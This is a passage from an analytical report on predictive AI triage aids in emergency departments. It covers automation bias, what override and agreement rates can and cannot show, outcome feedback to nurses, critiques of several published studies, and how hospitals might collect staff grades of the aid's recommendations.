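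A triage department should probably follow only some of these suggestions. Showing a short reason with more detail a click away is sensible, and one nurse wanted this, with the studies kept for "when I actually have time". Making the aid opt-in is riskier. At Rambam, doctors had to choose to open SHAKED, and they opened it less often as their shifts went on. Leaving out any mention of AI seems a mistake, even if staff are tired of the term, because a nurse who has learned where the aid is weak cannot use that knowledge unless she knows which recommendations come from it.

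The extra detail can be a counterfactual instead of a longer list of Shapley values. A counterfactual describes what would have to be different for the prediction to change. Some of the staff interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, a study of cardiovascular care, wanted a Shapley summary first and a counterfactual for cases that seemed uncertain. For the woman in the example, it might be "with a saturation of 96%, level 3", so the nurse would know it is worth measuring saturation again with a warmer finger or a better probe.

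Five of those interviewees stressed that trust grows slowly, through continued use. Explanations could support that process but not replace it.

### Telling staff what happened to the patient

A triage nurse learns little about the aid's accuracy from using it, because she sees each patient for a few minutes and may never hear what the doctors found. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) cites research finding that people who get little feedback on outcomes tend to judge a model by how often it agrees with them. A nurse who judges the aid this way would rate it highly even if it made the same mistakes she does.

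With case feedback, which researchers call outcome feedback, the hospital follows up with a nurse a few days after she and the aid disagree. It tells her the triage level each assigned and what happened to the patient next, such as a discharge, an operation or a transfer to intensive care.

The best evidence on the effects of case feedback comes from outside medicine. Ahn and colleagues asked 1,511 people online to predict whether couples who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date. Participants made each prediction alone, then revised it after seeing an AI's prediction, which was correct about 79% of the time. Some participants saw which factors influenced the AI's predictions in general, some saw which influenced its prediction for that couple, and the rest saw no explanation. In half of the conditions, participants also learned the real outcome after each couple. After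 two practice rounds, each participant judged ten couples that counted towards the results.

Outcome feedback led participants to give the advice more weight in both experiments, by roughly 0.3 standard deviations. Explanations had smaller effects that were not reliable. But feedback improved accuracy only slightly, and in the second experiment the improvement could have been due to chance.

Part of the reason is that feedback made people's predictions more extreme. If someone's own estimate is 30% and the AI's is 60%, going to 75% overshoots the advice and dropping to 20% contradicts it. With feedback, the share of predictions that overshot rose from 8.5% to 21.3%, and the share that contradicted the AI rose from 3.2% to 6.6%. Laxar and colleagues limited their measure to between 0 and 1, so it counted overshooting as full acceptance and contradiction as no movement.

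The contradictions often came after participants had followed the AI on one couple and then learned that their own first guess had been better. They trusted it much less on the next couples and often went against it. An experienced nurse may react less strongly to one bad result than an online participant paid a few dollars. She would also get her results days later, after seeing many other patients, which could weaken both the good and bad effects of feedback. No clinical experiment seems to have tested this.

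### Why memorable cases mislead

At UMass Memorial, the most persuasive feedback came by accident, when a patient had a seizure soon after a nurse rejected KATE's alert. Speaking to TechTarget, Ken Shanahan paraphrased the nurse's reaction as "KATE must've been seeing something differently than I was seeing".

He doesn't say what KATE had flagged, or whether it was related to the seizure. A more urgent triage level might not have changed what happened in those 20 minutes. And even if KATE was right about this patient, one case isn't enough to tell how often it is right.

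That requires the hospital to count every disagreement. Suppose nurses kept their own triage level in 500 of them in one month (an invented figure).

| Aid's recommendation | Became critically ill | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| More urgent than the nurse's level | 6 | 194 | 200 |
| Less urgent than the nurse's level | 4 | 296 | 300 |

Staff will talk about the six patients in the top row, and anyone who hears only about them will conclude that nurses should follow the aid's recommendations. The four patients in the bottom row support the opposite conclusion, because the nurse was right to insist on a more urgent level. Hardly anyone will remember the 194 patients who were fine after a nurse rejected the aid's warning.

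Those 194 don't prove that the aid was wrong, though. A hospital that sets the threshold for level 2 at 5% has already accepted 19 false alarms for every true case among patients right at the threshold. The chance that a nurse sees 20 such patients without one becoming critically ill is:

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

More than a third of nurses would therefore finish their first 20 warnings of this kind without seeing the aid proved right. Others might see a seizure in their first week. Neither group would have enough cases to judge the aid.

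A fair test compares the 6 in 200, or 3%, with the rate among similar patients at the same levels for whom the nurse and the aid agreed. If 0.5% of those patients became critically ill, the patients whose warnings were rejected had six times the usual risk, even though 97% of those warnings were false alarms. If the figure was also 3%, the warnings gave no extra information about risk. The comparison group also shows which patients the nurse and the aid both misjudged, who would be missing from a list of disagreements. Warnings that nurses accepted need to be counted separately, because prompt treatment may prevent the deterioration that would have shown the aid was right.

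This suggests giving each nurse feedback on her own cases, including the uneventful ones, with the department's totals above them. The totals might stop her from turning against the aid after one bad recommendation, or from following it blindly after one dramatic success. Ahn and colleagues gave participants outcomes one couple at a time, so their experiment cannot show whether totals would have that effect.

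## Supervising the aid: accepting and overriding its recommendations

When the nurse and the aid disagree about a patient, at least one of them is wrong, and the nurse has to choose a triage level before anyone knows the diagnosis. If her final level differs from the recommendation, she has overridden the aid. The agreement rate is the share of patients whose final level matches the recommendation. It is a poor target because a nurse can score 100% by copying every recommendation without using her own judgement. Managers may still be tempted to set a target for it because it is easy to calculate from the system's logs.

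### Why a high agreement rate is not a goal

In this example, which uses invented counts, 1,000 high-risk patients all belong at level 1 or 2. The nurse chooses a level for each patient and then sees the level the aid recommends.

| Who was right | Patients |
|---|---|
| Nurse and aid | 700 |
| Only the aid | 120 |
| Only the nurse | 90 |
| Neither | 90 |

The nurse alone gets 790 patients right and the aid alone gets 820. They disagree about 210. Suppose she accepts 60% of the aid's correct changes to her level and 20% of its wrong ones:

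790 + (0.6 × 120) − (0.2 × 90) = 844

The nurse is less accurate than the aid, but the two together are more accurate than either alone. She overrides 120 of the aid's recommendations, rightly in 72 cases and wrongly in 48. The pair is more accurate than the aid alone whenever right overrides outnumber wrong ones.

| How the nurse handles disagreements | Patients right | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|
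| Never changes her level | 790 | 79% |
| Accepts 60% of correct changes and 20% of wrong ones | 844 | 88% |
| Always follows the aid | 820 | 100% |
| Accepts every correct change and no wrong ones | 910 | 91% |

The agreement rates treat levels 1 and 2 as one group and levels 3 to 5 as another, so the 90 patients whom both placed too low count as agreement.

Nurses with the same agreement rate can get very different results. A nurse reaches 88% by accepting any 90 of the 210 changes. She would get 880 patients right if all 90 were correct, but only 700 if all 90 were wrong, which is far fewer than she would get right working alone.

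The benefit also depends on how often the nurse rejects wrong recommendations. If she still accepts 60% of the correct changes but accepts 47% of the wrong ones, she does no better than a nurse who always follows the aid. If she accepts 80% of the wrong ones, the aid gives her no benefit.

Overriding matters most when the aid gets worse. Suppose a fault cuts the number of patients that only the aid gets right from 120 to 60, and raises the number that only the nurse gets right from 90 to 150. A nurse who always follows the aid then gets 700 patients right, down from 820. A nurse who accepts 60% of the aid's correct changes to her decisions and 20% of its wrong ones gets 796 right, slightly more than the 790 she would get right alone.

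The 1,000 patients in this example are all high-risk. The aid's correct changes all raise their urgency and its wrong ones all lower it, so a nurse could get 910 right by always choosing the more urgent of the two levels. If the aid also recommended moving 600 lower-risk patients up, this rule would create 600 false alarms to catch 120 more high-risk patients. That may be worthwhile, but nobody can judge her overrides without counting both groups.

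### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice when one's own judgement or the evidence should have taken priority. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* describes two kinds of error that result: acting on wrong advice (commission) and failing to act because no prompt appeared (omission). A nurse who lowers a grey, sweating patient from level 2 to level 3 because the aid recommends it makes an error of commission. A nurse who takes the absence of a KATE alert as confirmation of the triage level she assigned may make an error of omission, since KATE could be making the same mistake.

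Accepting a wrong recommendation isn't always bias. If the aid is usually right about a certain kind of patient and the nurse has no evidence against it this time, following it is sensible.

A mammography experiment shows how strong the effect can be. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes how Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested categories that supposedly came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish the system's credibility, then made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

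| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group lost almost half its accuracy. The first ten cases matter for hospitals because staff may trust an aid too much if it does well in its first weeks. The numbers probably don't apply to triage, since a nurse is with the patient and can take another measurement, which a radiologist looking at a fixed image cannot do.

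*Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* (Tajima, 2026) cites a similar experiment, in which Kücking and colleagues asked 223 doctors and nurses to judge whether moisture had damaged the skin around a wound. Correct advice multiplied the odds of a correct decision by ten, which would raise a 50% chance of being right to about 91%. Wrong advice significantly reduced accuracy, though less so among people with more work experience.

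Clinicians also accept computer errors in ordinary practice. *Black Box Warning*, a review of language models in infectious disease, cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners. Clinicians evidently caught most of the errors, but relying on them to catch every one would have harmed some patients.

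Tajima's own study tries to calculate how accurate an aid must be if nurses rely on it. Its simulation multiplies the nurse's reliance on the aid by the aid's error rate. For a new nurse with a complex task and an aid of accuracy *A*, the average result is:

error rate = (0.671 + 0.301 × *A*) × (1 − *A*)

An aid that is right 89% of the time therefore leads to errors in about 10% of cases, and one that is right 70% of the time in about 26%. Tajima calls these thresholds illustrative, and a hospital shouldn't use them to choose an aid. The link between accuracy and reliance comes from online workers predicting the results of speed dates. More seriously, the formula assigns an error rate of zero to a nurse who ignores the aid, as if she never made mistakes. It therefore leaves out the patients whom good advice would save from those mistakes.

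### Anchoring and time pressure

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to a first number or impression. If the aid shows level 3 before the nurse has formed a view, she may look for reasons to agree. If she chooses first, her own level can become the anchor, and she may dismiss a correct alert. Changing the order therefore changes which mistake is more likely but doesn't eliminate anchoring.

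Egoda Kapuralalage, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical decision-making*, looked for this and other biases in 78 triage nurses at an Australian hospital. The nurses took tests designed to detect each bias and then triaged six written cases. Anchoring affected 82% of the nurses, and availability bias, the tendency to give too much weight to cases that come easily to mind, affected 62.8%. Neither these biases nor willingness to take risks had a statistically significant link with triage accuracy.

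The team suggests that biases may have little influence on well-trained nurses. That is possible, but the study is too small to show it. If 82% of the 78 nurses showed anchoring, only about 14 did not, and the study had only six cases for each of them. The nurses also worked without a triage aid, so the study can't show how an on-screen recommendation would affect them.

Time pressure, heavy workloads and complex tasks make automation bias more likely, according to *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*. Triage combines all three, and ACEP Now describes the limits on time and information as most intense there. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review of 140 studies, also lists time pressure and anchoring among the factors that make clinicians more likely to accept a wrong suggestion.

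Checking a recommendation takes time, while accepting it takes almost none. If, for example, the nurse and the aid disagree about 30 patients a day and a proper second look takes two minutes, supervision needs an hour of nursing time a day. If the department doesn't provide that hour, nurses will settle disagreements in whatever way the screen makes quickest. They will accept the aid's triage level if it is filled in by default, or dismiss the alert if one appears after they have chosen their own. Accepting and overriding should therefore take the same number of clicks, and someone should be free to take over the queue when a nurse wants to recheck a patient's breathing rate.

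### The Yale study

The best evidence on nurses using a predictive aid in live triage comes from *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care* (Taylor, Chmura and colleagues, *NEJM AI*, 2025). The team, from Yale and Johns Hopkins, studied the TriageGO rollout described earlier, in three emergency departments in the northeastern United States. They compared 174,648 visits before and after the aid started.

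Nurses assigned a triage level and also recorded whether they agreed with each recommendation, according to the news article *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025).

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Visits at level 1 or 2 | 27.3% | 24.9% |
| Visits at level 3 | 48.8% | 39.7% |
| Visits at level 4 or 5 | 23.9% | 35.4% |
| Critical-care patients at level 1 or 2 | 78.8% | 83.1% |

Nurses placed about four more of every 100 critical-care patients at an urgent level, but gave that level to a smaller share of patients overall. This is the most encouraging result in the study, because an aid that simply made nurses more cautious would have raised both figures. Among patients who needed emergency surgery, however, the share placed at level 1 or 2 did not rise.

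Patients also reached their first care area sooner, and the median stay fell by 15.6 minutes. The largest change was for critically ill patients, who left the emergency department for critical care more than two hours earlier.

Better triage of individual patients can't explain much of those two hours. If only the four or so patients in every 100 who moved to an urgent level had benefited, each would have had to save almost two days to produce an average gain of two hours. The aid may also have helped indirectly, by sending more people to the fast track and freeing staff for the sickest. But a transfer to intensive care depends on an empty bed there, which triage doesn't control.

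#### What else could have changed

The study had no comparison department that went without the aid over the same period, so other changes could have affected the results. The seasons changed, and COVID-19 was still disrupting hospitals during the rollout. The team adjusted for measured differences, but Levin and colleagues acknowledge in their later analysis that unmeasured ones may remain.

Visits rose by 9.6% after the aid was introduced, and in their economic analysis Levin and colleagues say shorter stays made room for the extra patients. But their model assumes that a department provides a fixed number of hours of care, so stays that are 5% shorter make room for only about 5% more patients. Something else probably accounts for nearly half the growth, such as patients returning after the pandemic or spare capacity the department already had.

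The financial estimate relies on that growth. Revenue rose by $15.4 million. Levin and colleagues count $12.6 million of this as extra operating margin if most costs are fixed, but only $0.9 million if costs rise with every visit. They publish their model, so a hospital can replace both assumptions with its own.

Several of the people involved stand to gain from good results. Besides the royalties due to Levin and Hinson, the economic analysis lists Danaher Diagnostics and Radiometer among its authors' affiliations. It is therefore important for a team with no such interest to repeat the study, although these ties don't make the results wrong.

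The study also stopped when patients left the emergency department. It can't show whether more of them survived or recovered.

#### High-agreement and low-agreement nurses

Taylor and colleagues also grouped nurses by how often they agreed with the aid. High-agreement nurses generally did better than the aid alone, and low-agreement nurses always did worse. A manager could easily conclude that nurses should agree with it more often.

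That conclusion doesn't follow, because good nurses would agree more often with a good aid even if they never looked at it. Suppose the aid is right about 82% of high-risk patients. Two nurses ignore it, and their mistakes are unrelated to the aid's. One nurse is right about 90% of these patients and the other about 70%. Their agreement rates would be:

- (0.82 × 0.90) + (0.18 × 0.10) ≈ 76%
- (0.82 × 0.70) + (0.18 × 0.30) ≈ 63%

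A better nurse can have a higher agreement rate than a weaker one even if the aid influenced neither of them. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that the high-agreement group may have had "greater clinical acumen independent of the CDS" (the decision support system).

The comparison with the aid alone is more informative, provided that it covers the same patients. Nurses who always followed the aid would have matched its score. The high-agreement nurses scored higher than the aid, so their overrides must have been right more often than wrong. This is good evidence for leaving the decision with them. The low-agreement nurses' overrides were wrong more often than right, and these nurses would have scored better by following the aid.

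But the study judged everyone by the outcomes the aid had learned from, which miss patients who need urgent treatment and then recover quickly. Some apparent mistakes by nurses who agreed with the aid less often may have been correct decisions about such patients. A hospital should review these nurses' cases before deciding whether the nurses need training, see unusual patients or have found a weakness in the aid.

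### Why nurses added nothing at Mount Sinai

The Mount Sinai study mentioned earlier seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions*, Nover, Bai and colleagues (2025) had 574 triage nurses predict, yes or no, whether each patient would be admitted. They collected 46,912 predictions at six New York hospitals in September and October 2024. Their model, trained on past visits, combined XGBoost for the structured data with a language model for the triage notes.

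| | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 81.6% | 64.8% | 85.7% |
| Model, 30% threshold | 85.4% | 70.8% | 88.9% |
| Model, 50% threshold | 86.7% | 45.3% | 96.7% |

The first two rows give the fairest comparison. The model flagged slightly fewer patients than the nurses but found more of the admissions, so it was better at this task. Accuracy alone is a poor measure here because only 19.4% of the patients were admitted. Predicting that everyone would go home would have been right 80.6% of the time.

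When the team combined the nurses' predictions with the model's at the 50% threshold, accuracy was 86.2%, slightly below the model's 86.7% alone. The team concluded that nurses added no value, but the way they combined the predictions made that result likely. The nurse and the model each had one vote, and predicting admission required a majority, so both had to vote for it. The nurse could therefore reject an admission the model predicted but could not add one it had missed, and missed admissions were about 80% of the model's errors at that threshold.

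The model's predictions also already reflected much of the nurses' judgement, because its inputs included the notes they had written and the ESI level they had chosen, which was one of its strongest predictors. Even "the model alone" therefore used a nurse's assessment, so an extra yes or no from the same nurse could add little.

A better combination would let nurses overrule the model when they feel sure. Cameron and colleagues, cited by Nover and colleagues, suggested this rule for a simple score after finding that nurses did worse than the score overall but better when they were confident. Nurses at Mount Sinai answered only yes or no, so their answers lacked the information about confidence that such a rule needs.

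The study also didn't test supervision, and the nurses predicted admission, which matters for finding beds but isn't the same as urgency. The results are consistent with Yale's, in that a model can outperform the average nurse but some nurses know when to disagree with it.

### A mortality effect too large to believe

*Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (Boğa, 2026) reports much larger benefits than the Yale study. Over 23 days in late 2024, the trial assigned 18,000 adults at a very busy public hospital in Istanbul equally to three triage methods: the ESI, the Manchester system and Infermedica, a commercial system that asks about symptoms, calculates a risk score and recommends a triage level to the nurse.

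| | Infermedica | ESI | Manchester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average wait for a doctor | 15 minutes | 25 minutes | 35 minutes |
| Complications | 4.42% | 7.15% | 10.25% |
| Patients classed as "poor risk" | 9.9% | 10.2% | 20.0% |

The odds of dying in the emergency department were 61% lower with Infermedica than with the Manchester system (odds ratio 0.39, 95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.47). If the software caused this difference, hospitals would have a strong reason to buy it.

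The confidence interval makes it possible to estimate how many patients died, because its width depends mainly on the number of deaths. The standard error is:

(ln 0.47 − ln 0.32) ÷ 3.92 ≈ 0.098

About 150 deaths with Infermedica and 375 with Manchester, or 2.5% and 6.3% of patients, would produce an interval of this width. All of these patients would have died before leaving the department. Deaths in emergency departments are normally well below 1% of visits, and this trial excluded anyone who was unstable or needed immediate lifesaving treatment.

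Triage alone could hardly have caused such a difference. It would have had to prevent about 225 of 375 deaths by getting patients to a doctor an average of 20 minutes earlier. Twenty minutes can matter greatly to someone with septic shock or a ruptured aorta, but most such patients should have been excluded as unstable. For six in ten of the deaths to depend on that delay, nearly all the dying patients would need to have looked stable on arrival but had a rapidly fatal condition that a doctor could treat.

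The groups also don't look comparable. Boğa classed patients as poor risk if they had badly abnormal vital signs or life-threatening symptoms, or needed immediate treatment. The Manchester group had twice as many of these patients as either of the other groups. With 6,000 patients per group, random assignment can't plausibly explain that gap, so either the assignment failed or the triage method influenced the classification. It is also unclear how 2,404 such patients entered a trial that was supposed to exclude them.

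Other details add to the doubt. The paper describes the study as both randomised and observational. The ethics committee approved it in June 2025, seven months after data collection ended. The committee waived consent on the grounds that nobody had intervened beyond standard care, although the hospital's standard method was not one of the three in the trial. The definition of "recovered" includes patients who died in the emergency department, presumably through an editing mistake. The reported error rate for Infermedica is 0.93%, supposedly from a review of 300 cases, but that would be 2.8 patients, which is not a whole number.

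Boğa warns that the results don't establish cause and effect, and suggests that enthusiasm for a new system may have improved performance. The mortality figure shouldn't influence a decision to buy an aid unless independent researchers can check the data and repeat the result.

### Inspira's own figures

Inspira Health's results with KATE are much easier to believe, but most of the details needed to judge them are missing. Under-triage of high-risk patients fell from 51.1% to 39.9% after the New Jersey hospital group introduced the aid in mid-2024, according to *AI and triage redesign*, a sponsored article in Becker's Hospital Review based on a discussion that KATE's maker co-hosted.

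This would be a useful improvement, though four in ten high-risk patients would still be assigned too low a level. The article gives no later figure for under-triage across all visits, and no figure for over-triage. Under-triage would also have fallen if nurses had responded to the alerts by moving everyone up a level. The article also doesn't explain who decided the correct levels, which leaves the same doubt as at UMass Memorial.

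Inspira created two nursing roles alongside the aid: a flow nurse, who manages patients' movement through the department, and a resuscitation nurse, who looks after the sickest. Stroke treatment began six minutes sooner and electrocardiograms for chest pain also improved, but an extra nurse assigned to the sickest patients might have achieved this without the software.

KATE's predictions also appeared on more records after the launch, rising from 80% to more than 90% as nurses' documentation improved, so the before and after figures may describe somewhat different patients.

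Inspira also gives nurses individual performance dashboards, which it uses to direct training. These could help a new nurse who keeps missing the same kind of patient. But if a dashboard counts every disagreement with KATE as an error, a nurse who wants a good score has a reason to accept alerts she believes are wrong.

### What an override rate can reveal

Published override rates from live triage are hard to find. *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains* (Waldock, Guni and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 studies of predictive tools in medicine. Of these, 64% reported only technical measures such as the AUC. Only 24% involved prospective deployment, so in most studies of this kind staff have no chance to override a recommendation.

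*An Integrative Review of Automation Integration in Emergency Nursing Practice* cites agreement of 76 to 92% between triage software and expert nurses. These figures compare an expert's assessment with the software's. They do not measure how often a nurse at a busy desk rejects a recommendation she has seen, so they do not imply an override rate of 8 to 24%.

Even a real override rate needs a clear denominator. In the worked example at the start of this section, the nurse overrode the aid for 120 of 1,000 patients, or 12%. But she and the aid initially disagreed about only 210 patients, so she overrode it in 57% of disagreements. A hospital using TriageGO would naturally report the 12%, and one using KATE, which alerts nurses only to disagreements, would report the 57%, even though their nurses could be behaving identically.

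The direction of an override matters more than the total number of overrides. Moving a patient down from the aid's level 2 to level 3 risks missing someone who is critically ill, while moving a patient up from level 3 to level 2 risks a false alarm. It makes sense for a senior nurse to quickly review some downward overrides, starting with patients the aid put at level 1. Requiring the same review for upward overrides would mainly discourage nurses from acting on a bad feeling about a patient.

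Changes in the override rate over time are worth investigating, but they have several possible explanations. A falling rate could mean that the aid has improved, that nurses have learned when to trust it, or that they have stopped checking its recommendations. A rising rate could mean that the aid has become less accurate or that staff are tired of alerts. The outcomes of the patients involved and the nurses' reasons for overriding, if the department records them, can help distinguish between these explanations.

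Setting a target for how often nurses accept or override the aid's recommendations would make the agreement rate unreliable as a measure. Nurses can meet a 95% agreement target by accepting every recommendation, and they can meet an override target by rejecting a few at random.

### How researchers measure reliance

Most experiments on reliance use measures that, like the agreement rate, do not account for whether the AI's advice was right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such experiments, found eight that used the agreement fraction, which is how often the person's decision matches the AI's. Another common measure is the switch fraction, which is how often people change their first decision after seeing the advice. The review separates these two from measures of *appropriate* reliance, such as over-reliance and under-reliance, which do account for whether the advice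 was right.

| Measure | Result in the worked example |
|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | 880 of 1,000 (88%) |
| Switch fraction | 90 of 1,000 (9%) |
| Over-reliance: wrong changes accepted | 18 of 90 (20%) |
| Under-reliance: correct changes rejected | 48 of 120 (40%) |
| Gain over the nurse alone | 54 patients |

A department can use the third and fourth rows to decide what to improve. This nurse resists bad advice fairly well but rejects too much good advice, so telling her to be more sceptical would be a mistake. Calculating these two rows requires a reference standard and her first decision, which an aid like TriageGO doesn't capture.

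The comparison in the last row needs less information about individual choices. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes it as an alternative used in some studies, which compare the results of people with the AI to those of people without it. This is also closest to what a hospital wants to know, but a poor result doesn't show whether nurses followed bad advice or ignored good advice.

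*Over-Relying on Reliance* (Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers pay too much attention to trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the AI's own task, and so miss other ways in which a tool can help or fail. Its point that clinicians don't simply accept or reject advice applies directly to triage. For example, a nurse who sees a recommendation of level 2 may keep a patient at level 3, but seat him where she can watch him and repeat his vital signs in ten minutes. The log shows an override, even though the recommendation has improved his care.

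Sivaraman and colleagues also point out that bad advice can have good effects. A clinician who receives a wrong diagnosis may order a test that reveals the right one, but an experiment that ends with the diagnosis would count only the error. The mammography study has this limitation. Many of the tools they have in mind, however, are more open-ended than a triage aid. The nurse and the aid both have to produce a number from 1 to 5, and that number largely determines how long the patient waits. Reliance measures are therefore more useful here than in most of medicine, as long as someone also asks what nurses did when they disagreed with the aid. Sivaraman and colleagues want researchers to keep using such measures, but in realistic conditions, and to follow the work through to the clinician's actual goal.

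Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, raise a different problem, which is that people change as they use an aid. Only 51 of the 274 randomised trials they reviewed dealt with this. They propose measuring four effects, shown here with invented results for the same 1,000 patients. A nurse triages 790 correctly if she has never used the aid, 844 when she first uses it, 835 after a year, and 775 if the hospital then switches it off.

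| Effect | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | First use against never having used it | +54 |
| Habituation | After a year against first use | −9 |
| Global | After a year against never having used it | +45 |
| Skilling | Switched off after a year against never having used it | −15 |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. It is still positive here, so a trial that measured only the global effect would miss both the growing automation bias and the loss of skill. If the nurse accepts 90% of the aid's correct changes and 70% of its wrong ones after a year, she gets 835 right. Her agreement rate would be misleading, because it would have risen from 88% to 96% while her results got worse.

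Many trials randomize, patient by patient, whether staff see the aid's advice. Wang and Baiocchi show that this gives biased results when staff adapt to the aid, because the same nurse treats both groups of patients. If using the aid has dulled her judgement, she will do worse when the advice is hidden, and the aid will look better than it is.

They propose randomising the nurses instead. Some have the aid throughout, some never have it, and others gain or lose it at different times. The software keeps running when a nurse can't see it, so researchers know what it would have recommended. For triage, this would need enough nurses and a department willing to take the aid away from people who have come to like it. The software would also have to stay the same throughout, so that researchers could tell whether the nurses or the aid had changed.

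## Collecting staff grades of the aid's output

Override logs show where the nurse and the aid disagreed, but not which of them was right. To find out, a hospital needs staff grades, which are nurses' or doctors' recorded judgements of whether a recommendation was right and, if not, what it should have been. Little has been published about collecting these grades for predictive triage aids. Most of the evidence comes from related settings, such as computerised versions of ordinary triage scales, a telephone advice line and language models in clinics.

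### Four signals and what they cost

| Signal | Cost to staff | What a hospital can learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent override | Nothing extra | Which patients the nurse and the aid disagree about | Nobody knows why the nurse disagreed |
| Override with a reason | A few seconds | Likely causes of disagreement | A hurried nurse may pick any reason |
| Quick rating, such as a thumbs up or down | One or two clicks | Faults that annoy staff | Most staff never give one |
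| Considered grade, given later with the chart open | Several minutes | The correct level and the kind of error | Too slow for every patient |

An override with no stated reason is the hardest kind of feedback to interpret. A nurse who moves a patient from the aid's level 2 to level 3 may have seen that he looks well, run out of beds, or clicked the wrong line.

Some departments therefore ask nurses to give a reason when they override the aid. Ontario's electronic triage tool prompts for one whenever a nurse changes the calculated score, according to Niagara Health's *Triage and ECTAS*. Six Taiwanese emergency departments have a similar rule. *Validation of a five-level triage system in pediatric trauma* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) covers 45,364 injured children seen there. Nurses overrode the computer's level for 1,144 of them (2.5%), nearly always choosing a less urgent one. These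 1,144 children had a median heart rate of 150, compared with 101 for the rest, and 78% of them were between three months and three years old. The most likely explanation is that the software treated frightened toddlers' fast pulses as a warning sign.

The nurses seem to have been right about most of the children whose level they changed. About 2.6% of these children were admitted to hospital or died in the department, compared with 10.7% of all the children the software had put at level 2, where most of the changed cases started.

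Physician's Weekly summarises a Canadian study in which nurses, by contrast, changed 8.5% of 229,744 computer-generated triage levels, mostly to a more urgent one. Both tools apply the rules of a triage scale and make no predictions, so neither override rate indicates how often staff would override a predictive aid.

Few staff rate an aid's answers, even when rating is quick. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant at a Brussels hospital that summarises patients' records and answers questions about them. In a one-month pilot, 28 doctors rated 47 of 815 answers, or 5.8%. The hospital then opened the assistant to all its doctors, nurses and students. Over the next five months, 1,028 people used it and rated 190 answers, less than 1% of the total. Griot and colleagues suspect that the pilot's volunteers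 were unusually keen. They also blame busy wards, the extra clicks and answers that were merely good enough.

The ratings that did arrive were hard to interpret. One doctor gave a thumbs up and then complained that the assistant had misreported an eye operation. Another gave a thumbs down because the answer was in Spanish. A third reported a hallucination because the assistant mentioned palliative care, which wasn't in the notes, but added that doctors were considering it. Ratings like these can alert a hospital to a software fault within hours, but they can't be used to calculate accuracy.

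A considered grade takes staff much more effort, unless grading is already part of their work. At a hospital in Porto Alegre, Brazil, the treating doctor entered a second ESI level for every emergency patient at the end of the visit, for administrative purposes. In *Accuracy of emergency department triage using the Emergency Severity Index*, Hinson, Martinez and colleagues (2018) used these grades to judge the levels nurses had assigned at triage. The team, which included two of TriageGO's developers, classed 16,426 of the nurses' 96,071 levels (17%) as wrong.

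The large number of grades let the team find patterns across cases. Among patients whom nurses had put at level 3, the odds of under-triage were about twice as high for those with a heart rate of 130 or more as for those with a normal heart rate. But the doctors graded each visit knowing what the patient had turned out to need, which the nurse could not have known.

### A usable grading form

If staff record only whether the aid was right, their grades can be used to score the aid but don't show how to improve it. A form with five questions would be enough for most cases.

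| Question | Possible answers | Use |
|---|---|---|
| What was the correct level? | 1 to 5, or "cannot tell from the record" | Gives the size and direction of the error |
| What kind of error was it? | None, wrong data, misread complaint, vital sign given too much or too little weight, missed risk factor, software fault | Points to a repair |
| What information did the aid lack? | Appearance, a relative's account, a late measurement, nothing | Separates a poor model from missing data |
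| How confident is the grader? | Sure, fairly sure, guessing | Identifies cases that need another opinion |
| What had the grader already seen? | The aid's recommendation, the nurse's level, the outcome, none of these | Reveals possible bias |

Suppose the aid recommends level 3 for a woman with a severe allergic reaction. The grader enters level 1, notes that the aid had no information about her swollen lips, and records that they are sure of the grade. A thumbs down would have shown the developers only that someone was dissatisfied. If many graders mention swelling, the hospital could add it to the data collected on arrival.

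*Triage accuracy and causes of mistriage* (Moon, Shim and colleagues, 2019), a Korean study, shows the value of asking what kind of error was made. Three expert nurses reviewed 1,267 triage records from two emergency departments, found 186 wrong levels and explained each mistake. In 64 cases the triage nurse had misapplied the scale's rules on pain, and in 47 the nurse had misjudged the symptoms that went with the main complaint. Training on the pain rules would not have helped with one of those 47 patients, a 70-year-old man whose chest discomfort scored only 1 out of 10 for pain. The experts moved him from level 3 to level 2 because he was also sweating and nauseated.

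Graders can choose "cannot tell from the record" because some records contain too little information to judge. Moon and colleagues excluded 91 records for that reason. If graders have to choose a level, their guesses will look the same as their firm opinions in the data.

The last question on the form matters because graders are prone to anchoring too. The Korean experts had to decide whether the nurse's triage level was valid, so they apparently saw it, and they agreed with it in 85.3% of cases. Agreement was much lower in a Turkish study of children in which the doctors did not know the nurses' levels. The two studies used different scales and patients, so anchoring probably explains only part of the gap.

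### Three reference standards

The *nurse's recorded level* exists for every patient and takes no extra work to collect. But if it counts as the correct answer, the aid can never score better than the nurse, and every nurse's mistake it corrects will count as an error by the aid.

An *expert panel* can judge what the nurse should have done with the information available on arrival. It is expensive, and experts often disagree.

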